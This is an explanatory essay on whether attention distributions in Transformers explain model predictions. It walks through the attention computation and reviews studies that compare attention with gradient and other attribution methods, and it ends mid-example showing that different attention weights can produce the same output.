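# Do attention distributions explain Transformer predictions? Concentration on single tokens and similarity across layers

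## What is an attention distribution, and what would it mean for it to explain a prediction?

The Transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, combines information from different positions in a text. At each position, the network computes an attention distribution, which is a set of non-negative weights that add up to one over the positions it can draw on. These weights are easy to extract and display. For example, if a program shades each word of a film review by its weight and "dreadful" comes out dark, the picture seems to show why the model classified the review as negative.

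Many researchers have presented pictures like this as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that this practice is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what one means by explanation, and the debate has continued since. Some of the disagreement is about experiments, but much of it arises because people use the word "explanation" for several different claims about a network that contains much besides attention weights.

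### How one row of weights comes about

A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the smaller of the two 2017 models), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention computation then multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe the query as a question, a request for information. The network scores that request against each token's key, and the scores determine how much of each token's value goes into the result. In one line:

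Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the number of components in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching components. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row, which makes them positive, then divides each result by the row's total so that the row sums to one.

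This example uses the three tokens "the cat sleeps" and the row for "sleeps", and all its numbers are invented. Here d is 4 and the query of "sleeps" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |
| sleeps | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

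The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "sleeps" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 1.58). Computing the weights for "the" and "cat" in the same way gives the other two rows of the attention map, a three-by-three grid with one row per query and one column per attended token.

Dividing by √d makes a row less peaked. Without it, "cat" would have received 0.87 instead of 0.67. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vectors with more components therefore produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which stalls training.

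Softmax weights also must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this constraint to attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that receive very large weights. Some recent models loosen the constraint. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned extra term in the softmax denominator that allows the weights on actual tokens to sum to less than one.

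### How much of the model lies outside the map

A Transformer produces many attention maps. Each attention block runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices and produces its own map. The smaller 2017 model has eight heads per block. It joins their outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to adding up a separate contribution from each head. The 2017 model has six encoder layers with one attention block each and six decoder layers with two each, so it produces 144 maps for one pair of sentences. The larger gpt-oss model, with 36 layers of 64 query heads, produces 2,304 for one text. A figure showing "the attention" of such a model therefore shows either one selected map or an average of many.

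A residual connection around each attention block adds the block's input to its output, so the vector at "sleeps" leaves the block as its previous value plus whatever the heads contributed. Even if a head gives "sleeps" a weight near zero in its own row, the information already at that position still passes through, and the attention map doesn't show this. Elhage and colleagues describe the vector at any depth as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, setting aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

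The feed-forward block comes after attention and processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. Because no information moves between positions, the block has no attention map. In one encoder layer of the 2017 model, the feed-forward matrices hold about two million weights and the attention matrices about one million. The query and key matrices, which produce the attention maps from the layer's input, hold a sixth of the layer's weights.

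In gpt-oss-120b, attention accounts for only 0.96 billion of the 116.83 billion parameters, but for nearly a fifth of the 5.13 billion active for any one token, because the model splits each feed-forward block into 128 parallel "experts" and uses only four of them per token. Parameter counts are weak evidence of how much a component influences a given prediction, but they are a reason not to assume that whatever shaped the output must have left a trace in the attention weights.

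Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. After the first layer, the vector at "cat" contains some information from "the" and perhaps from "sleeps", which researchers call context mixing. A map from the fifth layer therefore distributes weight over positions that no longer stand for their own words alone. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, make this a main objection to using attention as a measure of word importance, because the prediction depends on the entire path from the words to the output and the weights describe only one point on it.

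### What each type of attention can reach

Vaswani and colleagues placed attention in three parts of their model, which differ in what a query can draw on.

| Type | Queries from | Keys and values from | Positions within reach | Models that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | the input | the input | all, in both directions | BERT, RoBERTa, most vision Transformers |
| Masked decoder self-attention | the text so far | the text so far | the current one and earlier ones | GPT-3, LLaMA, gpt-oss |
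| Cross-attention | the decoder | the encoder's output | the whole input | the original Transformer, T5, Whisper |

The original Transformer has all three. An encoder processes a finished input, so every token can attend to every other. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and during training it must not use the words it is learning to predict. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become exactly zero. With this mask, the row for "sleeps" in the example would stay the same because "sleeps" comes last. "Cat" could attend only to "the" and itself. "The" could attend only to itself, so its weight on itself would be one whatever its query, and the most concentrated row in the map would carry no information.

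Other weights are also zero by design. Every second layer of gpt-oss restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens, so words further back get zero weight there, however relevant they are.

Cross-attention produces a rectangular map, with a row for each output token and a column for each input position. In the speech recognisers that *Relaxed Attention* (2021) examines, the input is audio rather than text, and the keys and values come from the encoder's last layer. Models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA have no cross-attention because they have no separate encoder; the prompt and answer form one sequence. Cross-attention was the first kind of attention that people read as an explanation.

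### From word alignment to explanation

Early neural translation systems compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it. Their quality fell on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the need for a single vector. Its decoder, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step, computed new weights over the source positions before each output word. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

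Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights on a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The plot resembled a word alignment, which translation researchers already used to record which source word each target word translates. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal. Where French reverses the English order, the weights followed the reversal. For "European Economic Area", the French "zone" aligned with "Area", and the next two French words aligned with "Economic" and then "European". For "l'" in "l'homme", the weights covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. They wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source position in generating the next word.

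This was a very favourable case for treating attention weights as an explanation, because a bilingual reader can check the grid, translation consists largely of matching words between languages, and the model had a single attention mechanism. The published evidence was four plots. Even here, each weight applied to a vector that summarised the whole source sentence with an emphasis on one word's surroundings, so reading it as the weight on that word was already an approximation.

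The reading then spread to tasks without any such correspondence. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models" but immediately restricted this to tasks with an alignment between input and output, such as translation or summarisation. Jain and Wallace quoted the line in 2019 as the common view in the field, without the restriction. Vaswani and colleagues had meanwhile mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, cite uses that include predictions in healthcare and the coding of clinical notes. Brauwers and Frasincar still describe each weight as "a direct indication" of how important a vector is. Convenience surely helped this reading spread, since attention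 supplies one number per token, the form that an answer to "which words mattered?" would take.

### Four claims under one word

Suppose a model processes "the cat sleeps" with the weights in the table and predicts the next word. Someone who says that the 0.67 on "cat" explains the prediction may mean only that people who see the attention map find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility, and researchers test it by asking people. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges decided whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely, but this is evidence about the judges, who would presumably have agreed just as closely about a map unrelated to the model's computation.

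The other property Jacovi and Goldberg define is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. People can't assess faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its predictions.

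A stronger claim than plausibility is that attention ranks the inputs by their effect on the output, so a higher weight on "cat" than on "the" means that "cat" mattered more. According to Jain and Wallace, most attention pictures assume that highly weighted words are "responsible for model outputs". This is a claim about faithfulness, and it can be checked against feature attribution methods, which score each input's contribution directly. Gradient attribution takes the derivative of the output with respect to a token's input vector, which measures how strongly a tiny change in that vector would change the output. A common variant multiplies the derivative by the vector. Leave-one-out attribution deletes a token or blanks out its vector, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes.

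Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which words a prediction depended on should use one of these methods, because they were made for that purpose. They acknowledge that removing a word may produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and that the output may shift for that reason alone. Still, attribution scores can show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Li and colleagues found words whose removal improved the model's prediction, such as "bonehead" in a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These words have negative leave-one-out scores. Attention weights have no sign, so a word with a large weight may have counted for the prediction, against it or hardly at all.

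The most demanding claim is exclusivity, which holds that the attention map is the only account consistent with the output. Jain and Wallace argue that if very different weights would have led to the same prediction, the original weights have no special status as its explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". Both positions make sense, but for different questions. We can't tell from a total of ten whether someone added seven and three or five and five, but if they added seven and three, it is still true that they did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is reasonable to ask for when the aim is to understand how a model links its inputs to its outputs in general.

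Elhage and colleagues focus on how information moves between positions more than on which words are important. They treat this movement as the basic action of an attention head, and the map as a record of which positions each head took information from. For a single head this is true by construction and needs no experiment, because 0.67 is the factor that multiplied the value vector of "cat". The claim is modest, though, because the information the head moved also depends on other matrices, which the map does not show, and later layers may not have used that information. It is more useful for explaining how a model works in general than for explaining a single decision, and Bibal and colleagues note that the debate has mostly been about single decisions.

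Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that each word contributes to the prediction independently of the others. Shading the words of a sentence by importance relies on this third assumption, but a phrase like "not bad" casts doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions as strictly true. They also expect every explanation method to fail on some input, because an explanation simplifies the model. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input. A method might then prove good enough for the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question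 answering, and a single counterexample would not justify discarding it everywhere.

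## Do attention weights agree with other measures of which inputs matter?

Researchers can test whether attention ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. They rank the words once by attention and once by scores from a feature attribution method, then compare the two rankings. Jain and Wallace made this comparison in 2019 for text classification, question answering and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

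### The recurrent models of 2019

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, and they tested no Transformers. The LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word. A single attention computation weights those vectors and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one attention distribution, so the comparison doesn't require choosing a head or layer.

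For the gradient score, Jain and Wallace took the derivative of the output with respect to a word's presence in the input, which amounts to multiplying the derivative with respect to the word's vector by that vector. They held the attention weights fixed, so the score misses any effect a word has by redirecting attention. Their leave-one-out score includes that effect. Both scores ignore sign, as attention weights do.

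They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The table shows the average τ per dataset. Where it gives a range, the range covers the dataset's classes or, for bAbI, its three tasks.

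| Dataset | Average length in words | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
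| AG News (business or world) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (questions on tiny stories) | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

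A τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the newsgroup posts, the figure is about 55%. The correlation was statistically significant for nearly every text in the hospital records because even a weak correlation is significant in a text of two thousand words.

The last column comes from a much simpler model, which passes each word's vector through one small layer without mixing it with its neighbours. Attention and gradients agreed far better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspect that context mixing in the recurrent encoder weakens the agreement. Jain and Wallace's result therefore gave a reason to expect weak correlations in Transformers, which also mix context. Without context mixing, the simple model classified texts about as well as the LSTM but did markedly worse at answering questions.

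Jain and Wallace concede that the choice of how high τ should be is subjective and that neither attribution score is the ground truth about the model, so they rely on a comparison. Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception.

### Why not use the attribution methods themselves?

Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers validate attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could simply report the gradients. They favor attribution methods because these typically follow the whole path from words to output, and that argument does not depend on how well attention correlates with gradients. They think no argument can be made for using attention when a developer wants to know which words are most relevant to a prediction.

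Gradients are also easy to compute, so convenience is not a good reason to prefer attention. They take one line of code in a standard framework and one fast backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova allow that attention may be useful for other goals, and mention an experiment in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

They also decline to endorse any particular attribution method, and the choice matters. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, while the gradient times the word's vector estimates the word's contribution. Both can be near zero for an important word if the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at many steps between a neutral baseline, such as all-zero vectors, and the actual input.

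Suppose a classifier's negative score is min(1, a + b) + 0.01c, where a, b and c are 1 if "dreadful", "awful" and "the" are present and 0 if they are absent. This model is invented, but scores commonly level off in this way. In a review containing all three words, deleting either "dreadful" or "awful" leaves the score unchanged because the other is enough by itself. Leave-one-out therefore gives the two strong words 0 and "the" 0.01. Integrated Gradients, starting from a review with none of the three words, gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. "The" therefore ranks first under leave-one-out and last under Integrated Gradients, even though both are computed correctly.

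### The same test on a Transformer

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on an LSTM like the one from 2019 and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of the encoder BERT. Their five datasets were two of film reviews, two of sentence pairs for inference (MNLI and SNLI) and one of Quora question pairs, where the task is to spot duplicates. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples each time.

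DistilBERT has many attention maps, so the researchers first had to reduce them to one score per token. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers together to estimate how much of each input token reaches each final position. Rollout assumes that information mixes only in the proportions given by the attention weights. They took the scores from the row for the classification token, a marker placed before the text. The classifier uses this token's final vector.

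They compared these scores with those from Integrated Gradients and four other attribution methods. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively, and both approximate Shapley values. These divide a prediction among the words by averaging what each word adds to every possible subset of the others. The table gives the average τ for selected pairs.

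| Model and dataset | Attention and Integrated Gradients | Attention and DeepLIFT | LIME and Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, MNLI | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, Quora | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| LSTM, SNLI | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
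| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| DistilBERT, Quora | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Attention correlated weakly with every attribution method on both models, never above 0.32 on the LSTM or 0.27 on DistilBERT. On the LSTM with single texts, this seems to be evidence against attention as a measure of which inputs matter, because the attribution methods largely agree with one another but not with attention.

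On DistilBERT, though, the attribution methods hardly agree with one another either. Attention rollout is closer to DeepLIFT on all five datasets than LIME, Integrated Gradients or Grad-SHAP is, so anyone who took DeepLIFT as the standard would have to reject those three before rejecting attention. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, have a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.18. The only moderate correlations are between each SHAP variant and the method it is based on.

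A low correlation shows that two rankings differ, but not which one is wrong. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier workshop version of this research, concludes from such figures that the methods are not interchangeable. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. For example, if two words contradict each other across a pair of sentences, it is unclear which is more important. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants had met conflicting explanations in their daily work.

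This makes low correlation weaker evidence that "attention is not explanation", but it doesn't show that attention is faithful. Much of Bastings and Filippova's argument still holds, because it is based on what the methods compute. A developer who follows their advice must still decide what to measure, such as the effect of removing one word or how much each word adds on average.

Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop using rank correlation for this purpose, try several methods and let people judge whether the results fit their intuition. Such judgements measure plausibility, though, and can't make up for the lack of a faithfulness test. They also suggest adding diagnostic tests, which seems more useful.

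A side experiment in the same paper gives a reason for caution in applying the 2019 results to Transformers. Neely and colleagues retrained both models with uniform attention, which gives every token the same weight. The LSTM lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every dataset. DistilBERT fell from 78% to 60% on MNLI and from 87% to 77% on SNLI. The 2019 dispute was therefore about the explanatory value of attention weights that the recurrent classifiers barely needed, but the Transformer needed them, at least for sentence pairs.

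### How unimportant words dominate a rank correlation

Part of the disagreement comes from Kendall's τ, which counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One hypothetical method scores the first six words from 0.01 up to 0.06 and "great" at 1.00. Another scores the first six from 0.06 down to 0.01 and "great" at 0.80. A reader would see the two heatmaps as the same explanation. But of the 21 word pairs, the 15 without "great" are in opposite order and only the 6 with it are in the same order, so τ is (6 − 15) / 21, or −0.43.

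The effect grows with the length of the text. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the k most important of n words and order the rest at random. The pairs among the unimportant words then cancel out on average, and the expected value is

τ = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With five important words, this gives 0.47 for a sentence of 19 words, the average in SST, but only 0.06 for a review of 179 words, the average in IMDB. Two methods can therefore agree perfectly on the important words and still get a value near zero. A higher value does not necessarily mean that they agree on those words, either. The IMDB value of 0.37 in the 2019 experiments is too high to come from a handful of key words, so it must partly reflect how the methods order words of little importance. We can infer little from it about whether attention and gradients would highlight the same five words.

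Jain and Wallace knew that irrelevant words add noise to τ. They answered that this noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much, and it did not. It should also have worsened the averaging encoder's results, but it did not. This reply is fair, but some of the extra agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores is expected, because a gradient multiplied by a word's vector is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing that vector.

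Comparing only the top few words would avoid the problem, but someone has to choose how many, and the two methods may select different words. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), on text summarisation, computes rank correlation over a selected set of features. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves and gives 0.99 for the Rashomon sentence. On their four datasets, the average agreement between pairs of attribution methods on DistilBERT is 0.15–0.18 with τ and 0.28–0.36 with r. Agreement is still low with r, so the choice of statistic explains only part of the disagreement. Pearson's r is also limited because one dominant word can produce nearly the whole correlation.

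Jukić and colleagues also found lower agreement on texts that a model classified correctly throughout training than on texts where its predictions varied. They suggest that easy texts contain plenty of evidence for the right answer, so small changes to the input barely affect the output. The review with both "dreadful" and "awful" is an example.

Context mixing also seems to affect how well the measures agree. When DistilBERT was trained with a penalty that kept each token's final vector close to its original one, the average r between attribution methods on SST rose from 0.28 to 0.60, while classification F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. If mixing causes problems for gradients as well as attention, it isn't an argument against attention alone. However, the penalty produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

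### Attention as an ingredient of an explanation

More recent studies combine attention with other information and check the result by masking words or comparing it with human judgement. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply every attention weight in a BERT classifier by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. They set negative gradients to zero and average the products over all layers and heads. Even a large weight then counts only if increasing it would raise the score of the predicted class.

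Eggen and colleagues feed these products into several versions of the Shapley formula. In the most successful version, the value of a set of words is the sum of the products from the classification token to those words. As they note, each word then adds the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value equals its product, up to scale. The improvement over raw attention in this version therefore comes from the gradient rather than from the Shapley formula.

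They used three metrics. For F1, they kept the top 20% of tokens, masked the rest and measured how well the new predictions matched the original ones. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the model's output after masking the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average drop after keeping only the top tokens, so lower is better.

| Scores from | SST-2: F1 / compr. / suff. | IMDb: F1 / compr. / suff. | AG News: F1 / compr. / suff. |
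|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention of the classification token | 0.735 / 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.752 / 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.897 / 0.087 / 0.208 |
| The same attention times gradient | 0.845 / 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.812 / 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.928 / 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.873 / 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.859 / 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.929 / 0.156 / 0.169 |

Raw attention is the weakest of the three everywhere. Attention times gradient comes close to SHAP, and clearly beats it on comprehensiveness for IMDb, with one forward and one backward pass where SHAP needs many forward passes. Eggen and colleagues also report an even weaker baseline that sums attention over all heads and layers. The printed formula for this baseline adds up each token's own row of weights, which always sums to one, so the baseline is a poor guide to what raw attention can do. More seriously, they include no gradient method without attention, so their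 results show that gradients improve attention but not whether attention adds anything to gradients.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to convert attention into importance scores. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the weight from the classification token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight from that token back to the classification token in each head. It learns from rationales, words marked as justifying the label. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the training rationales for two of the three datasets, but people annotated all the test sets. Mihaila always trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third.

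F1 here measures the overlap between the words a method picks and the words people marked. ExpNet scored 0.398 on film reviews, 0.468 on grammatical acceptability and 0.473 on hate speech. Raw last-layer attention, averaged over heads, scored 0.327, 0.353 and 0.362 on the same tasks. It scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all three and lower than SHAP only on film reviews. Attention rollout scored 0.133 on film reviews, lower than random marking, which scored 0.258.

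The acceptability results deserve little weight. Every existing method had to mark 15 words per sentence on this task, and raw attention had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214, which suggests that it marked nearly everything. Random marking scored 0.387, higher than all the existing methods, although an appendix lists 0.259 for the same baseline. ExpNet could vary how many words it marked. On a measure that depends only on how the words are ranked, ExpNet scored highest on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

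More fundamentally, ExpNet is trained to imitate annotators and tested on plausibility, meaning how well its explanations match theirs. Mihaila defends this by noting that tests based on removing words have their own problems, and describes the outputs as aligned with annotators' reasoning rather than as ground truth. A network that predicted human rationales from the text alone, without BERT's attention, might do well on the same test.

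Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) present a method called AT2 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. It gives each attention head one learned coefficient and scores a passage by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. To learn the coefficients from the model's own behaviour, they blocked random parts of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. This takes about 64,000 forward passes once, after which explaining a new answer takes little compute.

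The AT2 experiments covered decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. Attention averaged over all heads did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 beat both averaged attention and a gradient baseline throughout, and roughly matched a method that runs many new ablations for every example. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a match report. The head with the largest coefficient attended to relevant tokens, while averaged attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary one.

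This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with annotators, if we accept that an input matters when removing it changes the output. It also suggests that averaging over heads discards much of the information a developer could get from attention. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to image regions. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it keeps each head's average weight between a region and a stretch of generated text as a separate feature, and uses the resulting 1,152 features to predict the effect of blocking that region.

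## Can attention be changed without changing the prediction?

A more direct test than comparing rankings is to change the attention weights, keep the rest of the network fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. If the model predicts that a review is negative no matter which words receive the weight, it is hard to argue that the weight on "dreadful" caused that prediction.

### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

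Jain and Wallace ran this test on the recurrent models whose attention had correlated only weakly with gradients. For each text, they kept every word's vector unchanged, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times and took the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities. With two classes, this is the change in the probability of either class.

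"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a film review that the model classified as negative, with a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention heatmap highlighted the word "waste", but shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, shuffling hardly changed many predictions, even when a single word had held a large share of the weight, which is when a heatmap looks most like an explanation.

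Shuffling the attention weights did, however, greatly change the predictions for the hospital records of diabetic patients. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such a record almost determine the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight.

They also searched deliberately for misleading weights. An optimiser looked for the distribution that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01 of its old value, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two attention distributions p and q by Jensen-Shannon divergence:

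JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p / m) over all words. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms, or one bit, when they have no word in common.

For the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Many other texts had alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum. A large weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find. Jain and Wallace conclude that highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. They acknowledge that the model's own attention component might almost never produce the alternative weights, and that a text may have more than one good explanation.

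When a model is confident, the tolerance of 0.01 allows a large change in its score. A binary classifier computes a score and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped function. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a score of 6.2, and 0.988 to a score of 4.4. The score can therefore fall by almost 30% while the prediction stays within the tolerance.

### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero instead of moving them. They then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, because otherwise the output vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. They counted how often the classifier's decision changed.

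Their main model attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. They erased weights only at the sentence level, where documents average between 4 and 16 sentences. For each test document, they erased the largest weight and, separately, one other weight chosen at random. The table gives percentages of documents.

| Dataset | Neither erasure changed the decision | Only erasing the largest weight did | Erasing the random weight did, alone or as well |
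|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (10 topics) | 89.6 | 8.7 | about 2 |
| IMDB (10 ratings) | 84.2 | 12.2 | about 4 |
| Amazon (5 ratings) | 87.1 | 7.6 | about 5 |
| Yelp (5 ratings) | 87.7 | 8.9 | about 3 |

The largest weight clearly matters more than a random one, so the ranking contains information. But in more than four out of five documents, the decision stayed the same without the sentence that had the most attention. This is probably partly because many documents, like the review with both "dreadful" and "awful", contain more than enough evidence for the decision.

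To allow for this, Serrano and Smith erased weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention therefore often failed to identify the smallest set of items that supported a decision, though Serrano and Smith point out that the gradient order may not have found it either.

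The number of attention weights that had to be erased to change the prediction depended heavily on the encoder. In models that attended directly to the words of a document after a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of several hundred weights. They needed far fewer erasures when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This suggests that a recurrent encoder copies the evidence from a few informative words into the vectors of many others.

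### Why different weights can give the same output

In the simplest case, two tokens have the same value vector. Suppose "the" has the value (1, 0), while "dreadful" and "awful" both have the value (0, 2). Weights of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 give the output (0.1, 1.8), and so do weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, because only the total weight on the last two words matters. One heatmap would highlight "dreadful" and the other "awful", and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.28.

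The value vectors do not have to be equal, though. In the next example all four differ, and each has two components.

| Token | Value | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Output | | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |

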